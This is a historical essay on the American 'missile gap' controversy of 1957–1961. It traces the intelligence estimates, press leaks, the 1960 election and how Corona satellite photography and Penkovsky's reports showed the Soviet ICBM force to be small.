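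Every agency's forecast for mid-1961 was far too high. The Army and Navy forecast about 12 times the actual number of launchers, the CIA 37 times and the Air Force 50 times. For mid-1963, the Army and Navy forecast less than twice the actual number, the CIA between three and four times, and the Air Force about six times. The later forecasts were closer partly because the Soviets had begun to deploy a different missile, the R-16, by then. None of the three forecasts allowed for a Soviet decision to build almost none of the first model and wait for the R-16.

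The differences between the programmes mattered because they determined whether and when the Soviets could threaten SAC's bombers. According to the agencies, programme B would allow the Soviets to severely damage most of SAC's air bases by about mid-1961, and programme A would allow this late that year. Programme C would threaten American cities in 1961 but not the bomber force. An official who accepted the Army and Navy's view therefore had little reason to fear a missile gap.

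Kaplan writes that very few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the lowest figures seriously. The figures came from the Air Force's rivals for funding, and Navy intelligence also had a bad record. Its leading expert, Keith Brewer, had worked on the American atomic bomb during the war, and for years after 1949 he refused to believe that the Soviets had exploded one. The Navy went on estimating that the Soviets had only about a fifth as much bomb material as the other agencies thought. These underestimates made it harder for the Navy to persuade anyone of another low figure, even one nearer the truth.

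### Did missing evidence count?

The estimators knew they had found no missile force. In his review for the CIA, Stoertz writes that they decided not to treat the absence of firm evidence of deployment as proof that there was none. This was reasonable for the photographs, because analysts who had seen less than 4 per cent of the priority areas could easily have missed dozens of launchers.

Army intelligence thought the other agencies were dismissing good evidence. In its footnotes to the August estimate, it wrote that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". It saw no sign that the Soviets had made more ICBMs than they needed for testing. It believed that in January 1960 they could have fired only a few missiles in an emergency, probably from the test range. The Navy thought there was too little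 information to say that the first ten missiles had been ready by then.

The Army had the better argument because several kinds of evidence for a large force were missing, and Americans had searched for some much more thoroughly than for others. They could count test flights without sending a U-2 over Plesetsk, and Kent was confident that they had detected nearly all the successful ones. A force of 35 launchers would also have needed hundreds of trained men and a steady supply of missiles. Each absence was weak evidence by itself, but together they made a large force less likely.

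The other agencies also relied on a lack of evidence when it suited their forecast. In February they had rejected a force of 480 missiles partly because they saw no sign of the crash programme it would require. Yet they kept their forecast of 35 launchers by June, although they had seen no sign of those either.

Garthoff explains that estimators had a reason beyond the evidence to err on the high side. They believed that an underestimate of the Soviet threat could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead the United States to buy more defence than it needed. Even the Army accepted that it was prudent, for planning, to assume that the first Soviet missiles had been ready on 1 January 1960. The agencies then used this cautious assumption as the starting date for forecasts they called probable.

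SAC's own intelligence officers made the strongest claims about hidden missiles. According to Kaplan, Generals James Walsh and George Keegan gave briefings arguing that the Soviets had already deployed ICBMs and were hiding them in barn silos, medieval monasteries and strange buildings in remote places. Air Force intelligence did not claim as much, but it came to accept that the Soviets were probably concealing missiles. On this theory, no search could lower the estimate, because a photograph that showed only a monastery did not rule out a missile inside.

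### The British estimates

British intelligence had much the same evidence as the Americans. O'Daly shows that the British had access to American radar data from Turkey and the Aleutians, ran their own secret radar effort on Cyprus, and flew two U-2 missions over the Soviet Union. Yet British estimates of the Soviet ICBM force between 1957 and 1961 were more accurate than American ones. The British had not inflated their estimates of the Soviet long-range bomber force either.

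Stoertz attributes the American overestimate mainly to a lack of evidence. That lack made a large error possible, but it cannot explain why the Americans made a larger error than the British, who lacked the same evidence.

Historians attribute the difference between the American and British estimates mainly to what analysts assumed where evidence was missing. The Americans assumed that the Soviets were in a hurry to threaten SAC's bases. Soviet medium bombers and shorter-range missiles could already reach Britain, and no British service needed a large Soviet ICBM force to justify its budget. This probably made it easier for British analysts to expect fewer ICBMs, but it does not prove that they reasoned better.

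British estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, the ones that threatened Britain itself, were relatively poor for most of the period. Historians add that both countries' intelligence services were somewhat slow to change an established view. A cautious forecaster would have done well with the R-7, which the Soviets barely deployed, but less well with the shorter-range missiles, which they built in large numbers.

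Poor missile intelligence also affected British policy. In April 1960 Harold Macmillan's government cancelled Blue Streak, the country's own long-range missile, partly because it expected Soviet missiles to destroy the weapon on the ground. O'Daly concludes that the intelligence behind the decision later proved inaccurate.

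## The missile gap in Congress, the press and the 1960 election

While the agencies argued in secret about missing Soviet missiles, American newspapers published estimates of how many there would be. In July 1958 Joseph Alsop, a widely read columnist, used American intelligence estimates to compare the number of ICBMs the United States and the Soviet Union were expected to have in each of the next five years. *The Growing Missile Gap* (Phillips, 1959) repeated the figures in the magazine *The Reporter*. The last column of the table gives the number of Soviet launchers that actually existed, excluding those at the Tyuratam test range.

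| Year | American ICBMs (Alsop) | Soviet ICBMs (Alsop) | Actual Soviet launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1960 | 30 | 500 | 1 or 2 |
| 1961 | 70 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 1962 | 130 | 1,500 | a few dozen at most |
| 1963 | 130 | 2,000 | 105–120 |

Alsop's first two Soviet figures match the earliest dates in the agencies' forecast of December 1957. The agencies' forecast stopped at 500 missiles, but Alsop's figures keep rising by 500 a year. Factories working at the forecast's peak rate of 40 missiles a month would make 480 a year, so Alsop or his informant may have assumed that production would continue at that rate. Or he may have seen a higher Air Force estimate, though by February 1960 even the Air Force forecast only 640 Soviet missiles on launchers for mid-1963.

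The Air Force was probably the main source of the leaks, according to the historian Tim Naftali. He also said, at the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, that Alsop led the press debate with the leaked figures. The National Security Archive's *Into Politics With Kennedy and Johnson*, a CIA history of the agency's briefings for the two candidates, records that the Air Force's view of Soviet aims also reached Congress and the press.

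Once in print, the figures seemed to gain support from people who were only repeating them. On 8 January 1959 Grogan (1959), an assistant to Allen Dulles, listed recent clippings on the subject for colleagues at the CIA. The clippings included Alsop's July column, the article in which Phillips repeated its figures, and a new column in which Alsop praised Phillips's article. The next month The Harvard Crimson's *Missile Morass* included an estimate of 1,500 Soviet ICBMs by 1963.

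Phillips, a retired Army brigadier general, calculated that the Soviets would need to fire six ICBMs at a SAC base in the United States to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying it. At that rate, 300 missiles would be enough for 50 bases, and on Alsop's figures the Soviets would have that many by 1960. Phillips also wrote that the United States had located at least seven ICBM launching sites in western Russia. Nineteen months later the agencies still could not identify any operational site outside the test range.

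### Soviet possibilities and American plans

Alsop compared the number of missiles the American government planned to buy with the number the Soviet Union might be able to build. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence committee staff member, calls this a comparison of apples and oranges.

A fairer comparison would have set Soviet capacity against American capacity, or likely Soviet production against likely American production. The Gaither panel had called for a first American force of 600 ICBMs, so its members evidently thought that American industry could produce far more than the administration had ordered, but the administration had decided not to try. Licklider's *The Missile Gap Controversy* (1970) calls the gap the result of a deliberate decision by Eisenhower's government, which had many more bombers than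 the Soviet Union and did not need to match it missile for missile. American officials also hoped to have a better missile, the solid-fuel Minuteman, by about 1963. Soviet leaders made much the same choice in 1958, when they decided to build only a few R-7s and wait for the next model, a possibility that Alsop's figures did not allow for.

Howard Stoertz wrote in his 1968 CIA review that the intelligence agencies had contributed to the missile gap scare but had not caused it. He blamed Soviet successes in space and the public comparison of Soviet capabilities with American plans, and said that the agencies neither made such comparisons nor published their estimates. He was not quite right about the comparisons. In February 1960 the agencies wrote that if American forces developed as planned, the Soviet Union would have in 1961 "its most favorable opportunity to gain a decided military, political,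 and psychological advantage". They could not have reached that conclusion without comparing the two sides.

### The hearings of 1959

In January 1959 two Senate committees held joint hearings on missiles and space. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic majority leader and chairman of the Preparedness Subcommittee, was central to these inquiries. Neil McElroy, who had replaced Charles Wilson as secretary of defense, did not deny that the Soviet Union might get ahead in ICBMs. According to Time's *What About the Missile Gap?*, he argued that even a three-to-one Soviet lead was no cause for alarm while the United States had SAC's bombers.

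According to Licklider, the administration's spokesmen usually conceded a missile gap but denied a "deterrence gap", because they believed that no single attack could destroy all the American forces able to retaliate. The argument was sound if enough bombers could survive, but it was politically weak because voters heard McElroy, the secretary of defense, agree that the Soviet Union would have more missiles. On 1 December 1959, the day he resigned, McElroy still would not rule a gap in or out. "I don't say there will be. But there can be," he told reporters, according to the Press Association's *U.S. Bombers To Bridge Missile Gap*. He had ordered preparations to keep some of SAC's bombers in the air at all times.

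Critics noticed that the size of the gap also depended on which weapons officials counted. Symington (1962) complained in *Where the Missile Gap Went* that the administration had narrowed the gap in 1959 by adding unmanned bombers to the American total but nothing to the Soviet one.

### Kennedy's speech of August 1958

Senator John F. Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat running for re-election, took up the subject in the Senate on 14 August 1958. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, he credited James Gavin, a general who had recently run the Army's research programme, with the idea of a "missile-lag period". "The most critical years of the gap would appear to be 1960-1964," Kennedy said. He did not forecast missile numbers but said the Soviets would have "several times as many" as the United States. He said the country "can afford now, the steps necessary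 to close the missile gap".

Kennedy also proposed a formula that he called the deterrent ratio. It compared the sum of Soviet striking power, Soviet defences and the vulnerability of American forces with the sum of American retaliatory power, American defences and the vulnerability of the Soviet Union. The nuclear stalemate would hold only if the first total was no greater than the second. Kennedy admitted that this was oversimplified, and missiles and radar stations cannot really be added together. Still, the formula was a better guide to the danger than a count of ICBMs, because it took account of bombers and how well they could survive an attack.

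He expected Soviet leaders to use their missiles as a shield while they gained ground through small wars, subversion and the blackmail of American allies, and he thought this more likely than a Soviet attack. His remedies included more tanker aircraft for SAC, faster work on the Polaris submarine missile and the Minuteman, and more ships and aircraft to carry troops to limited wars. He blamed the administration, which he said had fitted its strategy to its budget when it should have done the reverse.

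### Gates and the "probable" estimate

On 13 January 1960, McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, told the House subcommittee on defence appropriations that earlier intelligence figures had "dealt with theoretical Soviet capability", and that for the first time he had an estimate of what the Soviet Union would probably do. Based on this estimate, he said the Soviets might at times over the next three years have a "moderate numerical superiority".

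Gates was describing the change of method in the estimate that the agencies were about to issue, not new information about Soviet factories. But Rovere (1960), in *The Missile Gap*, told British readers that people had taken Gates to mean that the CIA had somehow learned that Soviet production was less impressive than Moscow claimed. Staff members of the Senate space committee similarly cited Gates as saying that intelligence now had more accurate information on the Soviet stockpile, according to the CIA's *Testimony for the Senate Aeronautical and Space Sciences Committee*, a memorandum on Dulles's coming appearance of 29 January.

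Senator Symington accused the administration of manipulating the intelligence to hold down spending, a charge reported under the headline *Soviet Power Data Juggled to Balance Budget Symington Says*. His suspicion was understandable, because the new method had produced a more reassuring estimate just as the administration was defending its budget in an election year, and the evidence was secret. Estimates of Soviet intentions were also harder to check than estimates of Soviet factories. Richard Russell, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, was also unconvinced. He told reporters that the Soviet Union was producing ICBMs, while American output was "just a trickle".

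The charge of manipulation is weak. The Air Force had more reason than anyone to resist a low figure, yet its own forecast for mid-1961 was within the agencies' agreed range of 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers. Gates was more open to criticism over the word "moderate". According to Time's *The Coming Missile Gap*, the United States expected to have about 72 long-range missiles in mid-1961, including 40 Atlases and 32 Polaris missiles on two submarines. The agencies' range would have given the Soviet Union a lead of about two or three to one. Against the Atlases alone, the lead would have been between three and a half and five to one.

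### Three to one

Johnson's committees questioned Dulles in closed session and then called Gates. The senators found the testimony contradictory and announced that they would recall Dulles to clear up the "confusion". By then newspapers had published an estimate that the Soviet Union would probably have a three-to-one lead in ICBMs. Eisenhower was angry about the leaks, according to a press report headlined *Ike May Hit Out Today at Rocket-Race 'Leaks'*.

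At the JFK Library panel, the historian John Prados traced the three-to-one ratio to an exchange between Dulles and Symington. He said that Dulles refused to tell the senators what was in the new estimate, so Symington asked him to divide 36, roughly the estimated Soviet force, by 12, the American one. Dulles answered, and the next day the *New York Times* reported that the head of the CIA had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead.

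The exchange may have happened, but the ratio cannot have originated there, because McElroy was already defending a three-to-one gap in 1959. The American figure is also doubtful. When *Time* described the gap as still to come, it counted only three Atlases ready for use and estimated that the Soviet Union had perhaps ten ICBMs.

### Kennedy's claims in 1960

Kennedy announced his candidacy for president in January 1960 and spoke on defence in the Senate again on 29 February. By then he was arguing from uncertainty more than from any particular forecast. The JFK Library quotes, without a date, a passage that probably comes from the February speech. In it he said that he wanted to avoid "conflicting claims and confusions over dates and numbers". He said that Americans could not be certain of either security or disaster, and that if they had to err, he wanted them "to err on the side of security".

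He made the same case on 9 March in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at Luncheon Meeting, Mauston, Wisconsin*. He granted that nobody could be sure the Soviets would get the "tremendous lead in missile striking power which they give every evidence of building". He said the issue was the balance in 1961, 1962 and especially 1963, because Congress had to vote the money in 1960 to get even the first results in later years.

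This was a reasonable argument for insurance, because American missiles took years to build and a government that waited for proof of a Soviet force might respond too late. But the case for insurance also depends on its cost and on how likely the danger is, and Kennedy said that the Soviets gave "every evidence" of building a lead when the agencies had found no deployed missiles.

In the autumn Kennedy was less careful. In a televised debate with Richard Nixon, the vice-president and Republican candidate, he said the Soviets had made a breakthrough and "by '61-2-3 they will be outnumbering us in missiles". On the television programme *Meet the Press* in October, he said the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us in those very decisive weapons of war". On 18 October he told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, in Miami Beach that the country was "now threatened with a missile gap",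 quoting Maxwell Taylor, a former Army chief of staff. When a newspaper later wrote that Kennedy had mentioned the gap only sparingly, Symington counted at least nine campaign speeches in which Kennedy had warned of it.

Most of these statements were forecasts, and they agreed with the official ones. In August 1960 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most likely have 150 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 and 400 in mid-1963. *Time* reported that the United States planned to have about 72 and 200 to 250 in those years. The CIA's forecast therefore supported Kennedy's claim that the Soviets would be ahead, even without the Air Force's higher numbers. The Army and Navy's forecast of 50 Soviet missiles in 1961 and 200 in 1963 did not support it, because the United States would have been ahead or about level.

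### Eisenhower's silence

Eisenhower never accepted that the country was in danger. Asked about the gap at a press conference on 27 August 1958, he began to answer as if it might exist, then corrected himself: "I say it isn't a 'gap'". He said American bombers made up for any shortage of missiles. In 1960, according to Time's *I Have Difficulty in Restraining My Indignation*, he answered his critics by pointing out that the defence budget had grown from less than $12 billion in the year before the Korean War to more than $41 billion.

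Eisenhower had already seen the bomber gap disappear. The comparison of bomber estimates that his son John wrote for Andrew Goodpaster showed the president's staff how quickly an official forecast of Soviet forces could shrink, though it did not fully explain how the gap arose. When the missile dispute became a political problem, Eisenhower sent Goodpaster to see Dulles and Symington and find out what was behind it. Stoertz remembered that Dulles had his staff prepare a chart to prove that they "had not cooked the books for the election".

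Eisenhower could not answer the leaks in detail without revealing the U-2, which he would not discuss in public. The need for secrecy explains his silence until May 1960, when the loss of Powers's plane made the flights public, but it explains less of his silence in the six months between then and the election.

By then, however, Eisenhower had little to gain by describing the photographs. They covered so little of the Soviet Union that a critic could have replied that the missiles were somewhere else. The latest NIE did not support him either, because even the CIA's own forecast in it implied a Soviet lead by the following summer. Eisenhower probably had strong grounds to doubt the missile gap but no proof, although many later accounts say that he knew the truth and withheld it to preserve secrecy.

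Eisenhower last addressed the subject as president in his *Annual Message to the Congress on the State of the Union* of 12 January 1961. He wrote that the bomber gap "was always a fiction" and that the missile gap "shows every sign of being the same", which was confident but less certain. A month later Sherman Kent was less confident still, writing in his draft briefing note for Dulles that "we do not know precisely how many ICBMs the USSR now has".

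### What Kennedy knew

Dulles briefed Kennedy alone at his house in Hyannis Port, Massachusetts, on 23 July 1960, for a little over two hours. Five days later he gave a similar briefing in Texas to Johnson, now Kennedy's running mate. Both briefings covered Soviet missiles and long-range bombers. Day's *Of myths and missiles* draws on Dulles's letter to Eisenhower about the briefings. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles told him that this was a question for the Defense Department. Dulles pressed the White House to let Gates brief Kennedy too, but it refused at first and agreed only at the end of August.

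Day argues, correctly, that the briefing disproves the story that Kennedy knew nothing of the intelligence before he became president. Some later writers go further and conclude that Dulles told Kennedy there was no gap, but Dulles could not have, because he did not know it. According to the National Security Archive history, he kept very close to the NIEs. The NIE current in July was the February 1960 estimate, which projected 140 to 200 missiles by mid-1961 and included a warning about Soviet opportunities that year. Kennedy would have had good reason to think that the Soviet Union was moving ahead.

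Kennedy may never have learned how badly the agencies disagreed. They set out their three rival forecasts of the Soviet missile programme on 1 August, nine days after Dulles briefed him. Dulles saw him only once more before the election, for about half an hour on 19 September, and his record of that meeting mentions the Soviet space programme but not the missile forecasts. Kennedy might have heard of the dispute from Gates, other senators or the press, but nothing in Dulles's notes suggests that he did.

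Historians disagree about whether Kennedy believed in the missile gap. Fred Kaplan said at the JFK Library panel that he thought Kennedy believed the United States was behind in missiles. Symington wrote in 1962 that Kennedy had clearly believed it, though Symington had made the same claims and had reason to defend them. Thielmann, who is more critical, concedes that the intelligence agencies had supplied Kennedy's numbers, but cites a study's finding that Kennedy "chose to believe the Air Force numbers" over what administration officials told him. Zelizer, a historian of American politics, treats both gaps as issues that Democrats used to attack Republicans on national security. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, says that Kennedy lied about the gap in February 1961, but by then Kennedy was president and his secretary of defense had dismissed it.

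Kennedy could have both believed in the gap and exploited it. What Dulles told him supported his forecasts, so there is little basis for accusing him of inventing a threat. But he can fairly be blamed for leaving out the doubts he had acknowledged in March, when he told a small audience in Wisconsin that nobody could be certain of a Soviet lead. In October he told a national audience that the Soviets would have one.

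### Did the issue win votes?

Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, makes the strongest claim for the issue's effect on the election, arguing that Kennedy owed his victory largely to his skill in exploiting fears of Soviet superiority. Kennedy won the popular vote by fewer than 120,000 votes out of nearly 69 million. With a margin that small, almost anything that helped him could have made the difference, so the closeness of the vote is not evidence that the missile gap in particular decided the election.

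Polls that separated missiles from the other campaign issues would be better evidence. Separating them would be difficult even with good surveys, because Kennedy presented the gap as one part of a general decline that also included the space race and slow economic growth. Much of the foreign policy argument in the debates was about Cuba and two small islands off the Chinese coast, Quemoy and Matsu.

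The surviving evidence is mostly insiders' recollections. Stoertz said that the estimates were "sufficiently scary" to help people who wanted a new administration. His remark shows that the Democrats had useful material, but it doesn't show that the material changed anyone's vote. Gerald Ford, then a Republican congressman on the subcommittee that handled the CIA's budget, remembered Dulles and his colleagues describing Soviet power in frightening terms, but said in 1993 that he "didn't believe all that propaganda."

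Kennedy later discussed the missile gap in a White House meeting that he secretly recorded. Robert McNamara, his secretary of defense, said that "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon" had created a harmful myth. Kennedy joked that he had helped to spread it himself, as "a patriotic and misguided man", and suggested that Eisenhower's administration shared the responsibility. The joke suggests that he thought he had been mistaken, although a politician who had knowingly exaggerated might have made it too. He then asked whether someone could analyse the story of the missile gap, because it was "bound to be of historic interest".

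## How satellites and a spy ended the missile gap, 1960–1961

When a Soviet missile brought down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 in May 1960, American analysts had usable photographs of less than a seventh of the land where the Soviet Union could have put ICBMs. Eisenhower sent no more aircraft over the country. The search for missiles resumed 110 days later, when an Air Force plane near Hawaii caught a capsule of film dropped by a satellite.

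### How Corona worked

The Air Force had begun developing reconnaissance satellites in 1956. Its main design would develop film on board, scan it and radio the pictures to the ground. James Killian, who had led Eisenhower's study of surprise attack, and Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, doubted that existing technology could transmit enough detail. They preferred a simpler satellite that sent the film itself back to Earth. Eisenhower approved the idea on 7 February 1958, according to *CORONA*, a short history by the National Reconnaissance Office. He gave the work to the CIA and the Air Force jointly, under Richard Bissell, who had managed the U-2.

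Newspapers had written about the Air Force's spy satellites, so the government publicly cancelled this part of the programme and restarted it in secret. Kenneth Greer recounts this in a CIA history reprinted in *Proyecto Corona* (Ruffner, 1995). Most of the contractors and officers involved believed the cancellation and were furious. The launches were too loud to hide, so the Air Force announced them as a series of scientific flights called Discoverer.

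Each satellite left Vandenberg Air Force Base in California on a Thor, a medium-range missile used as the first stage. The second stage, the Agena, carried the camera into orbit and stayed attached to it. The rocket flew south over the ocean into an orbit that passed near both poles. The first successful satellite circled the Earth in about 94 minutes. The Earth turned about 24 degrees in that time, so each pass crossed a strip of ground further west than the last. The satellite made 17 circuits in about a day, and seven of them crossed the territory the Americans wanted to see.

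The camera was panoramic. Its lens swung from side to side across the line of flight and exposed a long, narrow picture with each sweep. As the satellite moved forward, each new picture slightly overlapped the one before. The engineers had to match the rate of the sweeps to the satellite's height and speed to avoid gaps between the pictures. The ground seemed to pass below at about five miles (eight kilometres) a second, or more than 50 feet in a five-hundredth of a second, so the camera also had to compensate for this movement during each exposure to prevent blurring.

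Getting the film back was the hardest part. On the seventeenth pass the Agena tilted down by 60 degrees and released the capsule. Small jets spun the capsule to keep it steady, a rocket slowed it so that it fell out of orbit, and more jets reduced the spin. After passing through the upper atmosphere, the capsule dropped its heat shield and opened a parachute. An aircraft trailing a large hook then flew over the parachute, snagged it and winched the capsule aboard. Releasing the capsule one second early or late moved the landing point by five miles. If the plane missed, the capsule would float until a salt plug dissolved and let in seawater, sinking it so that nobody else could find it.

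Corona's pictures were much coarser than those from the U-2. Its first camera could show details down to about 40 feet (12 metres) across, while the best U-2 camera could show details of about two and a half feet. A fuelled R-7 on its pad would have been little more than a speck in a Corona photograph, but its launch site, with a huge concrete pit, a railway, roads and fuel stores, was hundreds of feet across. The satellite could therefore find a missile site but could not show whether there was a missile on it.

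### Twelve failures and a success

Between February 1959 and June 1960 the Air Force launched twelve Discoverers, and all failed. Of the eight that carried cameras, four never reached orbit, three had trouble with the camera or film, and the last took its pictures but lost its capsule on the way down.

The failures had several causes. A programming mistake made one capsule come down near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, instead of near Hawaii. Another capsule pointed the wrong way when its rocket fired, and went into a higher orbit. The film tore in the vacuum of space until Eastman Kodak replaced its acetate base with polyester. The small rockets that spun the capsule tended to explode, so engineers replaced them with jets of cold gas. Bissell later called the effort "a most heartbreaking business". He explained that engineers could usually question the pilot or examine the aircraft after a failed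 test, but when they lost a satellite they had only some radio signals from which to guess what had gone wrong.

Discoverer 13 carried instruments instead of a camera, and a ship pulled its capsule out of the Pacific on 11 August 1960. The capsule was the first object anyone had recovered from orbit. Discoverer 14 followed on 18 August with a camera and 20 pounds of film. The next day Captain Harold Mitchell, whose crew had missed the previous capsule, caught this one on his third pass.

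That flight photographed more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The NRO puts the area at 1.65 million square miles, about a fifth of the country. Ruffner's figure is about 1.5 million, including parts of Eastern Europe. Interpreters found 64 airfields and 26 new sites for anti-aircraft missiles.

The system remained unreliable after its first success. Of the next four satellites with cameras, only the one launched in December 1960 returned useful pictures. One capsule sank before a ship could reach it, one satellite failed to reach orbit, and in the third the film broke after less than two feet had gone through the camera. The next useful film came from launches on 16 June and 7 July 1961. By the beginning of August the Americans had launched 17 satellites with cameras and obtained usable photographs from four.

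These dates help to explain why belief in the missile gap lasted for a year after the first Corona pictures. Only one mission had succeeded by the time Kennedy and Nixon contested the 1960 election, and the intelligence agencies had pictures from only two when they issued their next major missile estimate, in June 1961.

### How to show that something is absent

Photographs could prove that an ICBM site existed, but they could rule out other sites only in the areas they covered. To reject the forecasts, analysts therefore had to estimate how likely they were to have missed a large force.

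The strength of this negative evidence depends on coverage. Suppose that usable photographs cover a share *c* of the land suitable for missile sites, that the Soviet Union has *N* sites scattered at random across that land, and that interpreters recognise any site they see. The chance that any one site lies outside the photographs is 1 − *c*, and the chance that all *N* do is (1 − *c*)^*N*.

If the photographs cover a quarter of the land and there are 20 sites, the chance of missing them all is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. With four sites, it is 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent. The table below shows this chance for several levels of coverage. The first two levels come from the CIA's July 1960 study of U-2 photographs, and the last is close to what the agencies believed they had by September 1961.

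| Share of land photographed | Chance of seeing none of 20 sites | Chance of seeing none of 4 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% (U-2, priority areas) | 48% | 86% |
| 13.6% (U-2, all suitable land) | 5% | 56% |
| 25% | 0.3% | 32% |
| 50% | about one in a million | 6% |

In 1961 the agencies thought that a typical new ICBM complex would have eight launchers. At that size, the CIA's figure of 35 launchers for mid-1960 required only four or five complexes, so the CIA was right to say in July 1960 that finding no sites was "not surprising". Its 1960 forecast of 150 launchers for mid-1961 required about 19 complexes, and finding none by then would have been very surprising.

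The calculation also shows that photographs showing no sites could rule out a large force long before they could establish the size of a small one. With a quarter of the land photographed and no site found, the evidence favours four sites over 20 by about 100 to 1. An analyst who had considered 20 sites nine times as likely as four should then have considered four about eleven times as likely as 20. But the same evidence favours four sites over eight by only about three to one, and it favours no sites over four by about the same ratio.

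Soviet planners did not choose sites at random. If they preferred areas that Americans had not yet photographed, the chance of missing a large force was higher than the formula gives. This was a serious objection in 1960, because the U-2 had photographed the least ground in the areas where the CIA most expected to find missiles. The satellite reduced the problem because it crossed the whole country in strips and did not have to avoid Soviet air defences. Cloud still hid much of the ground.

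### Were the missiles hidden?

The Air Force raised a different objection. It argued that the Soviet Union was hiding its missiles, perhaps in barns and monasteries. If so, interpreters could look at a photograph of a missile site and not recognise it.

If interpreters recognise a site in a photograph with probability *d*, the chance of finding none becomes (1 − *cd*)^*N*. With a quarter of the land photographed and 20 sites, the chance is 0.3 per cent if they recognise every site, 7 per cent if they recognise half, and 60 per cent if they recognise one in ten. In the last case, even doubling the coverage to half the country would only reduce the chance to 36 per cent. To answer the Air Force, analysts therefore needed some reason to think they would recognise a missile site in a photograph.

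In 1961 the American intelligence agencies learned what Soviet missile sites looked like by comparing photographs of the Soviet test ranges with photographs of the rest of the country. In a new estimate of 21 September 1961, NIE 11-8/1-61, published as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they reported that the installations at the test ranges closely resembled the missile sites in the field. Interpreters could now look for that pattern instead of the concrete slab beside a railway that the agencies had imagined in early 1960.

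The shorter-range missiles provided a test of the method. The agencies had firmly identified about 50 sites for medium-range missiles, with some 200 launching pads, in a belt from the Baltic to southern Ukraine. All three layouts they saw strongly resembled launching areas at Kapustin Yar, the Soviet test range for such missiles. The builders had put the sites in woods to hide them from people on the ground, but they were still visible from above. The agencies estimated that the belt contained about 75 sites, so they thought they had found two-thirds of them.

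This was strong evidence against the theory that the Soviet Union was hiding ICBMs. It could have hidden them more carefully than its other missiles, but ICBM sites were larger and harder to disguise. The concrete pit, railway and oxygen supply that the R-7 needed would not fit in a barn. Soviet crews also trained on the equipment at the test ranges, so sites of a completely different design would have made their work harder.

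Wider coverage also let analysts check places they had relied on in earlier arguments. Many of the suspected ICBM areas had no complex as of the summer of 1961, and only four were still under active consideration. The agencies now had five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes. They had already suspected Plesetsk, Yurya and Verkhnyaya Salda, but not Yoshkar-Ola or Kostroma.

The agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. But two of the five complexes were in places nobody had suspected, so their idea of a likely area was imperfect. They acknowledged that there might be more construction in other unsuspected places.

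### What Penkovsky reported

The CIA also gained a source inside the Soviet armed forces. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, had friends among senior officers at the Ministry of Defence. He had offered to spy for the West, and in April 1961 he began meeting American and British intelligence officers in London while visiting with a Soviet trade delegation.

Penkovsky reported that Khrushchev's claims about ICBMs were a bluff. According to Bird and Bird, he said that senior Soviet generals considered the first ICBM a failure and that only a very small number were ready for use. He was right on both points. Yet in June, after his report, the agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers.

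The delay probably had several causes. Penkovsky was a new source who had volunteered, so intelligence officers had to consider whether the Soviet government had sent him. A false agent might have played down Soviet strength to make the United States relax. But a plan to make the missile force look small would have undone Khrushchev's own work, since he had spent more than three years trying to persuade Americans that it was large.

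A bigger difficulty was that Penkovsky had not counted the missiles himself but was repeating what generals had told him. Officers from other branches might disparage the new missile forces out of rivalry, as the American Army and Navy doubted the Air Force's claims. "A very small number" was also hard to use in an estimate, since it could mean four launchers or 25, and it did not help photographic interpreters decide where to look.

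Historians disagree somewhat about how much Penkovsky's information mattered. Bird and Bird credit him and the satellites together with resolving the question, but add that the true picture became clear only later in the summer. Garthoff gives most of the credit to the satellites. According to Gresham, a writer on military history, the agencies used some of Penkovsky's material in the September estimate. His report was probably most useful for explaining why the photographs showed few sites, since he could say that Soviet generals were unhappy with the missile. But he would have found it hard to convince the Air Force by himself, since its officers had already rejected low estimates from the Army and Navy.

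Soviet authorities arrested Penkovsky in October 1962 and executed him the following year.

### The estimates of June and September 1961

The official estimates began to fall before satellites had covered half of the Soviet Union. In briefing notes of 8 May 1961, the CIA told a senior official that the intelligence agencies were re-examining the evidence on ICBM production and deployment and might revise their earlier estimates. On 7 June the agencies completed NIE 11-8-61, which put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 operational launchers in mid-1961. The CIA had forecast 150 a year earlier.

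The agencies still thought that the Soviet Union had been deploying the R-7 steadily, if not in a hurry, but they disagreed widely. A few months later, Charles Cabell, the deputy director of the CIA, described the dispute to Kennedy's military adviser, Maxwell Taylor, in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 61* (Cabell, 1961). He wrote that the agencies' figures for mid-1961 ran from "a few" to 125, and that he now considered the June range of 50 to 100 "probably too high".

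Besides the photographs, Cabell had evidence from the test range. Early in 1961 the Soviet Union had begun testing at least one new ICBM, firing it more often than it had fired the R-7 but with much less success. The tests suggested that the sites were missing because Soviet leaders had built only a few launchers for the cumbersome R-7 and put their effort into a replacement. Analysts were now also confident that the pause in R-7 tests in 1958 and 1959 was a sign of technical trouble.

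In the September estimate, the agencies cut the figure to 10 to 25 launchers and did not expect it to rise much in the coming months. The low end allowed for a few launchers at Tyuratam and one operational complex, perhaps Plesetsk. The high end allowed for a few more complexes that nobody had found. In three and a half months, the midpoint of the official range had fallen from 75 launchers to 17.5.

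Even this estimate was too high, since the true figure was four, or six with the pads at Tyuratam. In his 1968 review for the CIA, Howard Stoertz noted that the agencies later lowered the figure again. But an error of a few launchers no longer affected the main conclusion. If the United States had about 72 long-range missiles in mid-1961, as it had planned, it led by between three and seven to one even on the September figures. The agencies judged that the Soviet ICBMs could do terrible damage to some American cities but were only a limited threat to SAC.

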